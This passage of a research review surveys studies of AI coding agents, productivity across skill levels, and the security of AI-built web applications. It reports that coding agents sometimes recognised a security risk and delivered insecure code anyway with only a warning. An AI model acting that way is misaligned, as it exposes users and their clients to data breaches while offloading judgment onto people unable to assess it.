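The accountant can check a fee because she can see it on the invoice. She can't see whether a stranger could open every client's invoices by changing a number in the web address, because her program would look the same either way. In the time model, her subject knowledge makes her less likely to miss a fault in the sums, but no less likely to miss a fault in the security.

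*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) provides the best evidence on how common such faults are. The researchers collected 9,041 public projects made with Claude Code or with Lovable, a service that builds web applications from written requests. AI had written the first commit and at least 90% of both the commits and the lines in each project. The researchers drew a random sample of 200 from the 984 web applications live on the internet. AI auditors searched each one for weaknesses, and two of the researchers checked every remaining candidate by hand, keeping only those that an attacker could exploit.

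They found 1,186 vulnerabilities, and 91% of the applications had at least one. They rated about two thirds of the vulnerabilities as high or critical in severity. The most common were failures to check whether a user has permission to see or change something. In one application, a note in the code said that password checking would be added later, but it never was, so anyone could log in with just a registered email address.

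More than half the vulnerabilities (55.5%) broke a security rule that the user never mentioned, such as checking permissions on the server or cleaning up text that visitors type in. An experienced developer might ask for these protections or notice they were missing, but a user who judges only what appears on the screen has no reason to, since the application works without them.

Deng and colleagues then tested whether different requests would help. They took 70 of the vulnerabilities, restored each project to its state before the fault, and asked an agent for the same feature again, three times for each set-up. The baseline was a short, plain-language request to GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model. No request mentioned the relevant security rule.

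| Change to the baseline | Runs in which the fault came back |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| Ask for code that is ready for production | 11.0% |
| Give the agent a standard set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Ask the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Use a stronger model | 26.2% |
| Use a weaker model | 39.5% |
| Give detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

Asking for code that is "ready for production" takes no technical knowledge, and it cut the rate by more than half. The model evidently had much of the missing security knowledge but did not apply it to a casual request. In about a fifth of the runs where the fault returned, the agent recognised the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment. Such a warning is of little use to someone who can't tell whether it matters.

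The result for detailed technical instructions casts some doubt on the view that knowing more always helps. Deng and colleagues think the agent followed those instructions literally and used less of its own judgment. The users most at risk may be those who know enough to dictate a design but not enough to notice that it lacks a permission check. The experiment doesn't show that real experts do worse, because the researchers wrote the instructions and deliberately left out the security rule, which a security expert would probably have included.

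Deng and colleagues also had no information about the makers, some of whom may have been professional programmers who chose not to read the code. The researchers audited no comparable set of applications written by people, so the 91% figure, which describes software that AI wrote almost entirely, doesn't show how much safer the same applications would have been if a programmer had made them.

The case of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is similarly ambiguous. Its founder said he "didn't write a single line of code" for it, but also that he had a vision for the technical architecture, so he may have known a good deal about software. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how the security company's researchers browsed the site in early 2026 and within minutes found a key in its code that let anyone read and change the whole database. Fortune (2026) reported that the database included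 about 1.5 million passwords for bots, tens of thousands of email addresses, and private messages. The problem was that nobody with the right knowledge had checked the site before it went live.

People can detect some faults without knowing how to code. The Israeli security company Red Access told Axios (*AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data*, 2026) that it had found 380,000 publicly accessible items made with tools from Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, held sensitive company data. Axios confirmed several cases, including internal financial information from a Brazilian bank. On some services, an application was public unless its maker changed the setting. Replit's chief executive replied that public applications are meant to be reachable, and Base44 said that the owners of two of the reported applications had made them public on purpose. An accountant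 could test for this mistake by opening her application's address in a browser where she isn't logged in, but she would have to know to check.

The risk also depends on where the software runs. If the accountant's fee calculator stays on her own computer and reads a file she already has, it has no login page to get wrong, and her knowledge of the accounts is enough to catch most of what could go wrong. If she puts it on the web so that clients can look up their own fees, she needs someone to check who can see which data.

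## Whether more autonomous tools change who gains

The assistants in the early trials could only advise, whereas an agent can take on a whole task and return finished work. There is a theoretical reason to expect this difference to change who benefits.

Ide and Talamàs (2023) argue in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* that AI that only advises mainly benefits the least knowledgeable people, while AI that works by itself mainly benefits the most knowledgeable. Their paper, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025, is a mathematical model of how firms divide up problems and contains no data on people using AI.

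### Who solves which problems

Each person in the model has one unit of time and a level of knowledge, z, between 0 and 1. She attempts a task that contains a problem of unknown difficulty and solves it if she knows enough. Someone with z = 0.7 can solve 70% of the problems she meets. When she gets stuck, she can ask a more knowledgeable person, who spends a fraction h of a unit of time on the question, even if he can't answer it. Ide and Talamàs call those who attempt tasks "workers" and those who answer questions "solvers".

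One solver has time to support

n(z) = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

workers. If a question takes half a unit of time and workers solve half their problems alone, a solver can support four of them. If they solve 90% alone, he can support 20.

The most knowledgeable people become solvers, because solvers apply their knowledge to many people's problems, while workers apply theirs only to their own. The best solvers are matched with the best workers. Good workers ask fewer questions, so their solver can lead a bigger team and use any extra knowledge on more problems. The least knowledgeable workers get help from the least knowledgeable solvers.

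### Why autonomy reverses the result

In the first case, AI can answer questions but can't attempt tasks. Ide and Talamàs assume computing power is so plentiful that some sits idle and its price falls to zero. Workers who know little can then get free help from AI that doesn't compete for their jobs, though it does compete with the human solvers.

An autonomous AI can attempt tasks as well as give advice, so it competes directly with workers. Its price rises to the value of what it could produce working alone, so its advice is no longer free. The best problem solvers gain a supply of AI agents that all know the same amount and are available in any number. These solvers switch to leading teams of agents, and the people they used to help have to ask someone less knowledgeable.

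The table shows incomes calculated from the model's equations, using the values in Ide and Talamàs's illustrations, where knowledge is spread evenly across people and h is 0.5. Someone who could solve every problem would earn an income of 1 working alone.

| | Least knowledgeable person (z = 0) | Most knowledgeable person (z = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Weak AI (solves 42.5% of problems), advice only | 0.43 | 1.56 |
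| Weak AI, autonomous | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Strong AI (solves 85% of problems), advice only | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Strong AI, autonomous | 0.43 | 2.00 |

Compared with AI that only gives advice, autonomous AI raises the income of the most knowledgeable person and lowers that of the least knowledgeable, whether the AI is weak or strong. But the least knowledgeable person still does better with a strong autonomous AI than with none, because its advice is good enough to be worth paying for. People who know about as much as the autonomous AI always lose from it. For example, the income of someone who solves 42.5% of problems would fall from 0.58 to 0.43 when the weak AI arrives. Total output is higher when the AI is autonomous, so a rule that limited AI to giving advice would reduce both inequality and total output.

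### What the result depends on

These results depend on several assumptions. Computing power has to be plentiful compared with human time. Getting help has to take fairly little time, or autonomous AI can harm even the most knowledgeable people. The AI also has to know less than those people, who lose in an extension where it knows as much as they do. There also has to be more work than people and agents can attempt. When Ide and Talamàs drop that assumption, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed.

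The model also simplifies two things that matter a great deal for programming. It puts all knowledge on a single scale, so it can't describe a veteran who is expert in Python but new to the invoicing code. It also assumes that agents know when they are stuck, so the solver sees only the problems they failed to solve. A coding agent may instead return a wrong answer that passes every test, as Nguyen found with the unexplained 0.27 in his physics program.

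The prediction that experts gain most from autonomous agents depends heavily on how quickly they can check the agents' work. With the strong AI in the table, the most knowledgeable person can lead about 13 agents, because each needs her help on only 15% of its tasks. If she had to check every result, and each check took as long as answering a question, she could lead only two. After paying for them she would earn 2 × (1 − 0.85) = 0.30, far less than the 1 she could earn alone. If each check took a twentieth of a unit of time, she could lead 20 agents and earn 3.

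### Three generations of tools on GitHub

The model predicts incomes across an economy, but studies of coding agents mostly count code, so they can test it only loosely. Demirer and colleagues' study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers is the most useful here because it applies nearly the same method to three generations of tools. They estimate that weekly commits rose by a cumulative 40% with autocomplete, 140% with supervised agents and 180% with autonomous agents. Published releases rose much less.

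People who use autonomous agents generally use supervised ones too, so the researchers credited the autonomous agent with the commits it wrote and the supervised agent with the rise in all other commits. All the figures are for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, since people use a new tool intensively at first. In their check on tools without AI, commits settled about 23% higher after developers adopted Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on any machine. That is probably an upper limit on how much the figures are distorted by people adopting tools at busy times, since Docker may itself make them more productive.

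They then divided developers into four equal groups by their weekly commits before adopting the tool. The table gives each group's percentage rise in commits, with its earlier weekly average in brackets.

| Activity before adoption | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | 85% (0.9) | 217% (0.4) | 105% (0.3) |
| Second quarter | 26% (3.3) | 113% (1.5) | 35% (1.4) |
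| Third quarter | 21% (7.8) | 79% (4.2) | 17% (4.0) |
| Most active quarter | 21% (24.4) | 62% (20.7) | 7% (20.2) |

The least active developers had the largest percentage gains with every kind of tool. The least active quarter's percentage gain was four times that of the most active quarter with autocomplete, and 15 times with autonomous agents.

Percentages exaggerate the difference because the least active developers started with so few commits. A 217% rise from 0.4 commits a week adds less than one commit, while a 62% rise from 20.7 adds about 13. The most active developers added the most code in every column. Their extra output supports the view that experts gain most only if the most active developers are the experts.

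### Why activity is a poor measure of skill

There are good reasons to doubt that the least active developers are the least expert. Demirer and colleagues observe only public code. A senior engineer who writes private code for a bank all week and fixes something in a public project once a month would fall in the least active quarter, while a student who publishes every exercise could fall in the most active. Spare time also matters, because someone who already codes ten hours a day can't add many more, whereas an occasional contributor can take up a hobby project she had put off.

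The least active quarter of the sample also contains few complete beginners, one of the groups the dispute is about. To be included, developers had to have made commits at least 11 weeks before they adopted the tool, and the researchers excluded services such as Replit and Lovable, which mainly serve people who don't program.

Comparing the columns is also risky because different people adopted each tool. Before adopting them, autocomplete users averaged about 18 commits a week and agent users about six. Among the tools that can work as supervised agents, the rise was 199% for Claude Code, 94% for Codex and 43% for GitHub's own agent. Demirer and colleagues suggest that Claude Code, which people mostly operate by typing commands, may attract more sophisticated programmers who would benefit more from any tool. If so, skilled people gained more from agents, which is the opposite of what the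 activity groups seem to show.

Models also improved while the tools became more autonomous. Among developers who started using Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect was fairly stable for months, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The growth in the effect from one generation to the next therefore reflects better models as well as greater autonomy. The agents of late 2026 are more capable than any in this study.

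### Microsoft's engineers in 2026

Personnel records measure experience better than public commits do. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) uses such records for tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, where all three work. It studies the company's introduction of two command-line agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, between January and April 2026. The tools were not randomly assigned. The engineers already had Copilot's autocomplete, chat and built-in agent, so the study measures what the new agents added to those.

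Engineers who started using the agents in the first full week of January merged 24% more pull requests than the researchers estimated they would have merged otherwise (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The researchers based that estimate on colleagues who never used either tool. The increase lasted through the four months.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared each engineer's weeks with the agent to the same engineer's weeks without it. At three days of use a week, mid-level engineers merged 21.3% more pull requests, while more junior engineers and senior managers had larger increases. The pattern was similar for length of service. Engineers who had been at the company for 5 to 15 years merged 21.5% more, and both the newest and the longest-serving engineers had larger increases.

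This looks like Ide and Talamàs's prediction that a strong autonomous AI benefits people at both ends of the knowledge scale. The resemblance is probably a coincidence, because their middle group loses income by competing with AI, and a count of merged pull requests doesn't measure that.

A simpler explanation may account for part of the C shape. Suppose a manager writes code one week in three and spends the other two in meetings. He uses the agent only in the week he codes and merges nothing in the other two, so the comparison counts work he might have done anyway as a gain from the agent. This distorts the results less for engineers who code every week. New engineers' output also rises as they settle in. The researchers excluded anyone with less than six months' service for this reason, but they warn that settling in may still explain part of the very large rise for people in their first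 year. Pull requests also have their usual weaknesses as a measure.

Junior engineers had 13% to 14% lower odds of trying Copilot CLI than mid-level engineers, while engineers one grade above mid-level had about 22% higher odds. By contrast, newer developers at Microsoft had adopted autocomplete more readily than experienced ones in 2022 and 2023. More autonomous tools seem to attract more senior users, and Sarkar found a similar pattern in data from Cursor. The juniors who adopt these tools may still gain at least as much.

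Staff who answered a survey after an internal training event gave a possible reason. One said the agents suited senior developers, who can break work into smaller pieces and review the results, and doubted that juniors, who "don't know what they don't know", could use them as effectively. A principal-level developer said a coding task often took five to ten clarifying prompts, each followed by a wait of 10 to 15 minutes, which left time for reviews and meetings. These are opinions from people who chose to attend the event, but the way of working they describe suits someone with other work to do during the waits.

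### Agents and unfamiliar languages

A developer's career stage doesn't show whether they are familiar with the work they are doing. Quispe and Xu studied familiarity directly, using the public work of 5,346 developers who began using Claude Code between April 2025 and January 2026. They dated each developer's adoption from the first commit that named Claude as co-author, and compared early adopters with developers who had not yet adopted it.

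Before adoption, the early adopters worked in an average of 0.9 programming languages a month, counting months with no public work as zero. In the month of adoption, that average rose by 2.5. They started using about 1.2 languages that had not appeared in their earlier record, roughly four times the usual rate. About a third of that increase came from the languages in the first Claude commit. About two thirds of the rise in languages per month remained when the researchers removed every commit that named Claude.

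Developers who had worked in few languages generally added the most new ones. Quispe and Xu split developers into two halves by their commit activity before adoption, then split each half into specialists, who used few languages, and generalists. Among the more active developers, specialists started 0.98 extra new languages in the first month and generalists 0.30. Among the less active, the figures were 2.39 and 1.02. They argue that this resolves the conflict between the trials, where beginners gained most, and Ide and Talamàs's prediction about autonomous AI. In their account, a developer's gains depend on how many unfamiliar languages they have left to enter, combined with a general ability to specify and check the work.

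The result fits the claim that AI helps most on unfamiliar ground, but part of it follows from the measure itself, since a person who has used two languages has more left to start than a person who has used ten. The measure also counts languages rather than useful programs. The researchers assign a language to each file, so an agent that adds a short setup script to a Python project can add a language that the developer never needed. But they also found that developers' work became more evenly spread across languages, so the new ones were not all trivial additions. The selection effect that the researchers acknowledge also remains, because new projects can prompt people to install the agent.

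Quispe and Xu's data don't support the theory's prediction about ability. If active developers are more able, the model predicts that they expand more, but they expanded less. Quispe and Xu consider the comparison unreliable, because a developer with a sparse public record has more languages that can count as new. Demirer and colleagues' activity groups have the same weakness.

### What a better agent replaces

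This evidence still fits two readings. Better agents may remove the need to know the programming language, so that people gain most where they know least. Or agents may shift the scarce skill from writing code to specifying and checking it, so that people who are good at specifying and checking gain most.

In Quispe and Xu's model, the benefit of an assistant that only suggests text is γ × s minus the effort of using it, where s is the developer's skill in that language and γ is how much the assistant adds to it. A developer who knows almost no Rust therefore gets almost nothing from it. When she hands a share λ of the work to an agent, the agent contributes λ × a × z(A), where z(A) is its competence and a is her general ability to specify and check. Her skill in Rust isn't in this term, but her general ability multiplies it, so someone with none gets nothing however good the agent is. The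 model also assumes that checking takes less effort for people who know the language. These are assumptions rather than findings, but they show how not knowing a language can stop being a barrier while general ability still matters.

The evidence on languages and the large percentage rises among less active developers support the first reading. A study by Kumar and others of 19 developers who used Cursor's agent on real tasks supports the second. *Agentic Much?* (2026) reports that developers in that study who handed over a whole task succeeded less often than those who split it into parts. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), the main barrier was that the agent lacked the developer's tacit knowledge, which people use without writing it down. The agent is from 2025, and a newer one may need less help with splitting up a task, but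 it would still have to get the unwritten knowledge from somebody.

The two readings imply different outcomes as agents improve. If agents replace knowledge, the gap between people who know a subject and people who don't should shrink with each new model. If the scarce skill has moved, the gap should shrink on today's tasks and reappear on the larger ones people then give to agents. Under both readings, the graduate at the invoicing company can make the chart of late payments without learning R. They differ on the late-payment fee, where somebody still has to tell the agent which clients are exempt.

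## How productivity is measured across skill levels

Whether better agents narrow the gap between people depends partly on how the gap is measured, because it can shrink as a ratio while growing in absolute terms. Suppose a senior developer finishes two tasks a day without an assistant and a junior finishes one, and with an assistant the senior finishes 2.6 and the junior 1.5. The junior's output has risen by 50% and the senior's by 30%, so the senior now does 1.73 times as much as the junior instead of twice as much. But the senior's lead has grown from 1 task a day to 1.1.

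This happens over a wide range of figures. If the senior produces R times as much as the junior unaided, and their output grows by the fractions s and j, then

- the ratio between them falls when s < j
- the gap between them grows when s > j / R.

Suppose a coding tool raises a junior developer's output by 50%, from 1 task to 1.5 in the same time, and a senior's by 30%, from 2 tasks to 2.6. The senior gains more tasks (0.6 against 0.5), but the ratio of her output to his falls from 2 to about 1.7. Both happen whenever the senior's growth is between 25% and 50%. If she starts out ten times as productive as the junior, the range is 5% to 50%. A firm with a limited number of licences would care about the extra tasks, while a junior who wants to know whether he is catching up would care about the ratio.

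The same choice changes the size of the average gain. Demirer and colleagues give the example of one developer who goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another who goes from 100 to 110. Their individual gains of 100% and 10% average 55%, but their combined commits rise from 101 to 112, or 11%. (The paper gives about 5% because it divides the average increase by the combined total.) The researchers averaged individual percentages because they wanted to measure the effect on the average user. For supervised agents, this method gave a 109% rise in commits. Multiplying each activity group's percentage by its earlier output suggests that total commits rose by only about 70%, because the least active developers strongly affect the average percentage but produce few of the commits.

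Time savings also need converting to output per hour before they can be compared with output gains. If the time per task falls by a fraction c, output per hour rises by c / (1 − c), so halving the time doubles the output. The 55.8% time saving in the 2022 Copilot trial therefore means 126% more tasks per hour. Comparing the 55.8% directly with the 26% rise in pull requests at Microsoft and the other two companies makes the two results look closer than they are.

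### People who would have improved anyway

Many studies sort people into weak and strong by what they produced before the tool arrived. Some of the people in the weak group are weak, and others had a month of holidays, meetings or one very stubborn bug. The second kind will recover whether or not anyone gives them an assistant. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it has a simple form:

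expected later output = average + r × (earlier output − average),

where r, between 0 and 1, is the share of the earlier differences between people that lasts. Suppose the average developer merges 10 pull requests a month and r is 0.6. A group that merged only 4 will on average merge 6.4 the next month, a rise of 60%. A group that merged 16 will fall to 13.6, a drop of 15%. A researcher who had handed out an assistant between the two months, and who looked only at before and after, would conclude that it helps the weak a great deal and harms the strong.

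The remedy is to compare low performers who got the tool with equally low performers who did not, since both groups will recover. A randomised trial provides this comparison group automatically, so the problem doesn't affect the Microsoft split by earlier output. Observational studies have to construct one. Demirer and colleagues paired each adopter with a similar non-adopter, then sorted the pairs by the average of the two people's earlier commits. If they had sorted by the adopter's commits alone, the bottom group would have contained many adopters who were only in a quiet spell, paired with non-adopters who were not.

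Percentage changes can also mislead when the baseline is small. A developer who normally makes one commit a week might, by chance, average 0.5 or 1.5 during the baseline weeks. When she returns to one a week, her output appears to rise by 100% in the first case and fall by 33% in the second. The average of the two is a 33% rise, although her normal output hasn't changed. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by extending the baseline from 11 weeks to 52 and found that the bias was very small.

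Grouping developers by what they do after the tool arrives is no more reliable. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company and found that the quarter of adopters who used AI most roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. The researchers treat this pattern as descriptive, not causal, because developers also use the tool more when they are having a productive spell.

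### Who and what a study leaves out

At that company, the measured gain depends heavily on the comparison group. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. He and colleagues followed 802 developers. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests per month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, an increase of 109%. But that figure includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. Comparing AI users with non-users would have been more misleading, because the early adopters were nearly two standard deviations more productive than their colleagues before they used the tools.

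He et al. prefer to compare each developer with his or her own earlier months and with colleagues in the same calendar month, which gives a gain of 46%. Two other standard methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give 14% and 18%, and neither is clearly different from zero. He et al. think these two estimates are too low because the gain grows with use. That is reasonable, but the estimates for this one company and one measure still range from 14% to 109%.

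After adopting AI, ordinary engineers opened an estimated 27% more pull requests, senior engineers 42% more, and engineers in the two grades above them 39% and 38% more. Chance could easily explain the differences among these four grades. Managers had the largest increase, at 86%, probably because they had written little code before.

METR ran into a harder version of the problem when it repeated its 2025 trial with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the new trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten from the first trial and 47 new ones, who had a median of ten years' experience. They listed more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories, and METR again chose at random the tasks on which they could use AI. With AI, tasks took returning developers an estimated 18% less time (confidence interval from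 38% less to 9% more) and new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), and both intervals include zero.

The new developers tended to work on smaller and younger projects. If the size and age of the codebase caused the 2025 slowdown, they should have gained more than the returning group, but their estimated gain was smaller. This is hardly evidence against that explanation, though, because the gap between the two estimates is about as large as its standard error.

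METR is more concerned about the developers and tasks missing from its data. Many developers now refuse to do half their work without AI, and the pay for taking part had dropped from $150 an hour to $50, which gave them less reason to agree. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

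A trial can underestimate the time AI saves if developers don't submit the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI would cut the time by 5% on 75 of them and by 60% on the other 25. If she submits only the 75, the trial measures a 5% saving, but her saving across all 100 tasks would be about 19%. The missing tasks are probably also less familiar, since a job that takes 20 hours by hand and two with an agent is likely to involve a library or language the developer doesn't know well. Leaving such tasks out makes any difference between familiar and unfamiliar work look smaller than it is.

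Other faults were less serious in METR's judgment, but they make the numbers harder to read:

- Some developers didn't finish tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the hardest ones, the tasks left in the no-AI group are the quick ones, which makes AI look worse.
- Developers who ran an agent on one task while working on another found it hard to report how long either took.
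- Some said that the finished work itself differed, for example in code quality or in how many tests they wrote, depending on whether they had AI.

METR (2026) concludes that AI tools probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, that its estimates are likely a lower bound, and that the data are very weak evidence for the size of the change.

TFD, a blogger, reanalysed METR's published data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) and found that tasks took 6% less time with AI across the whole sample. The reduction was 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted a saving of at least an hour and 5% on the rest. In a second model, which let the gain vary by developer, the largest individual gain was estimated at 25%. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the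 best cases in the data, which raised the overall estimate to 20%.

These figures show that a plausible amount of selection could hide a speed-up several times larger than the measured one, but not that it did. TFD picked the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a bigger difference, reported no margins of error, and says the 20% figure is not a best guess. However, the split agrees with METR's first trial, in which AI caused no slowdown on the issues where developers had expected it to help most.

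METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, participants were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, the older Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active time to make a script for training a language model run faster. People with the newer model reached the older model's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the researchers set the task, participants couldn't hold back tasks they dreaded. However, the experiment measures the gain from using a newer model instead of an older one, and it could show how expertise affects that gain only if the researchers recruited people who differed in how well they knew the subject.

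### From code to finished software

The gain a study finds also depends on which stage it measures, from writing code to delivering it to customers. Demirer and colleagues get their 180% rise in commits by adding the separate effects of autocomplete (36%), supervised agents (109%) and autonomous agents (34%). The same sum is about 50% for the number of projects a developer contributes to and about 30% for releases. The table shows how the gain shrinks for autocomplete and supervised agents.

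| Rise after 21 to 30 weeks | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

The researchers' model of this chain explains the pattern. If the work arriving at a stage grows by a factor A and the human effort there stays the same, the stage's output grows by the factor

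[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) / σ.

Here θ is the weight of the incoming work at that stage, and σ measures how easily more of that work can replace human effort. The estimate of σ is 0.25, which is low and makes ρ equal to −3. With θ set at 0.5 for illustration, doubling the incoming code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%. Once code is plentiful, the people who check it and decide what to do with it limit output.

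The estimate for releases is the least certain in the table. The method compares people with their own earlier average, so it excludes anyone who published no release in the baseline weeks, which is most of the sample. Among Claude Code users, about 2,800 of 17,300 remain. Releases also take time to prepare, and the increase was still growing gradually over the 30 weeks. Each release may also contain more than it did in 2024, which a count of releases would miss. However, the number of new applications rose on the Apple, Google and Chrome stores while total use of new applications in their first three months did not, which doesn't suggest a large hidden gain. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that the researchers expect better AI to ease the human bottlenecks in time.

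Public GitHub projects are an odd sample, since many of them never had customers. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, instead study 718 companies, using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The data cover about 300 million events recorded between January 2021 and March 2026. They compare firms that adopted AI tools earlier with firms that adopted later or not at all. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Completed items in task-tracking systems, which close only when the work reaches the live product, rose by a small amount that could be zero, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%.

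A flat count of finished items could hide a real gain if firms used AI to take on bigger ones. To test this, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each item, and found no change in the average. They trace the shortfall to code review, which took longer after agents arrived, drew more comments, and sent a larger share of changes back for revision. The timing of adoption was not random. A firm also counts as an adopter even if few of its engineers use the tool, which lowers all of these figures. But this affects code output and finished work alike, so it can't explain why code output rose while finished work barely did.

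The skill group that gains most at one stage may therefore not gain most at the next. If the graduate at the invoicing company doubles his pull requests but the developer who reviews them has no more hours than before, customers may receive nothing more. The graduate would still show the largest gain in a study of commits.

### One person's gain as another's cost

Reviewing other people's code can reduce an expert's own output. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) examines Microsoft-owned open-source projects before and after GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021. GitHub recommended the preview for only some programming languages, so the study compares projects and contributors in those languages with the rest. The least active contributors made 43.5% more commits and opened 17.7% more pull requests.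 Core contributors, who know the projects best, made 19% fewer commits and did 6.5% more reviewing. Pull requests needed 2.4% more rework before merging.

The researchers think the experts lost time because they had to deal with the newcomers' extra code, which is separate from how useful Copilot was to experts who used it themselves. A table of who gained would leave out this distinction and appear to prove that beginners benefit and experts lose.

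The numbers call for caution, partly because the researchers know which languages Copilot supported but not who was using it. They also sorted people by earlier contributions, so regression to the mean would produce the same rise at the bottom and fall at the top without any tool. The comparison with other languages removes that effect only if contributors' activity fluctuates just as much in those languages. A 6.5% increase in reviewing also seems too small to explain a 19% fall in commits, unless reviewing already took up most of the core contributors' time. The Copilot preview was also much weaker than any tool of the past three years.

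The company that He and colleagues studied handled the same pressure differently. Pull requests tripled while the number of human reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. Senior engineers' own output still rose, but the share of pull requests that a human looked at fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers covered 84% by the end, up from about 19%. The rate at which developers undid merged changes stayed flat, as did the number of later fixes. If reviewing this way does harm, it has not yet shown up in those measures, and they may not be able to detect it, for example if fewer engineers understand each part of the system.

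Measuring each person's productivity separately can miss a net loss to the company. Suppose an AI assistant saves a graduate 20 hours a month, but a more experienced developer spends 12 more hours a month reviewing and repairing the code he submits. If an hour of her time is worth two of his to the company, it gains 20 of his hours and loses the equivalent of 24, even though both individual measurements are accurate.

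This spillover also undermines trials that assign the tool to individuals. If a random half of a team gets an assistant, the other half reviews the extra code and produces less of its own, which makes the tool look better than it is. Assigning the tool to whole teams, as the electronics manufacturer did in the trials Cui and colleagues analysed, keeps most of the spillover inside the group that has the tool.

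### Reviews that combine the studies

Combining many studies should average out some of these problems, but not those the studies share. A meta-analysis by Maier and colleagues found large gains in laboratories, almost none in open-source projects, and an overall effect of 0.33 standard deviations (95% interval 0.09 to 0.58). At that effect size, an average programmer with AI does about as well as someone at the 63rd percentile without it.

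Few settings have an effect close to that average. The true effects seem to vary between studies with a standard deviation of about 0.47, which implies that AI would bring no gain or a loss in about a quarter of settings. The studies with a lower risk of bias had an average effect of 0.08, compared with 0.50 for the others, though the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.089). The cumulative estimate stayed level as newer studies were added, which the researchers take as a sign that better models may not be the main cause of gains. However, a cumulative estimate changes slowly, and this one includes no studies published after 2025. In Demirer and colleagues' data, by contrast, the gain grew as the tools improved.

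Measuring gains in standard deviations can distort comparisons between groups. If an assistant saves everyone ten minutes, the effect is 0.5 standard deviations in a class of students whose times have a standard deviation of 20 minutes, but 0.2 in a mixed group of professionals whose times have a standard deviation of 50 minutes. The students would appear to gain more than twice as much, only because their times vary less.

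Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed 45 papers in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* and decided that the literature was too varied to pool. The papers used 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes, typically about five each. Even "task completion time" could mean a stopwatch reading, a developer's guess at a percentage, or agreement with a questionnaire statement. Of the findings based on people's perceptions, 71% were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measures.

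Wittig and colleagues report that junior developers seem to benefit more and that results for seniors are mixed. They base this on very little evidence, since only six of the 27 papers that set out to study productivity discussed developer experience as an influence on their results. One of the five papers they cite for the juniors' advantage is METR's 2025 trial, which recruited only experienced developers and so has no data on juniors.

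Lobentanzer (2026) argues in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* that short, self-contained tasks measure what the tool can do when little background knowledge is needed, while field trials measure what people gain once they have to fit its output into real work and check it. If so, the large laboratory effects and the near-zero open-source effects could both be right.

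### What a better study would record

Most of these problems have known remedies, but no study has yet applied them together. The first is to measure knowledge separately from output. Before anyone receives the tool, a study could test each participant on the programming language and ask how long they have worked in that codebase and how well they know the subject. It would then randomize when each participant may use AI, on both familiar and unfamiliar work.

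The study should also describe the code each group works on. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers gained 44% in repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, though the true gain in the older ones could be zero. If senior engineers maintain the old repositories while juniors work in the new ones, juniors will seem to gain more even if the tool helps everyone equally on the same code.

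To account for tasks that developers withhold from an experiment, researchers could collect each developer's full list of upcoming work before explaining the rules, then report which tasks were left out and how much time the developer expected AI to save on them. They could also assign a fifth of the tasks to the no-AI group instead of half. Participants would then do fewer tasks without AI, and the margin of error would widen by only about a quarter.

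A study should count everyone's time, including the hours spent on review and on repairs in the following months. It should also record whether the change reached customers and report totals for whole teams alongside the figures for individuals. Reporting the unaided baseline and both the percentage and absolute gain for each group would let readers calculate whichever measure they need. Because tools change so fast, the study should state the model and its date, and log how much each person used it.

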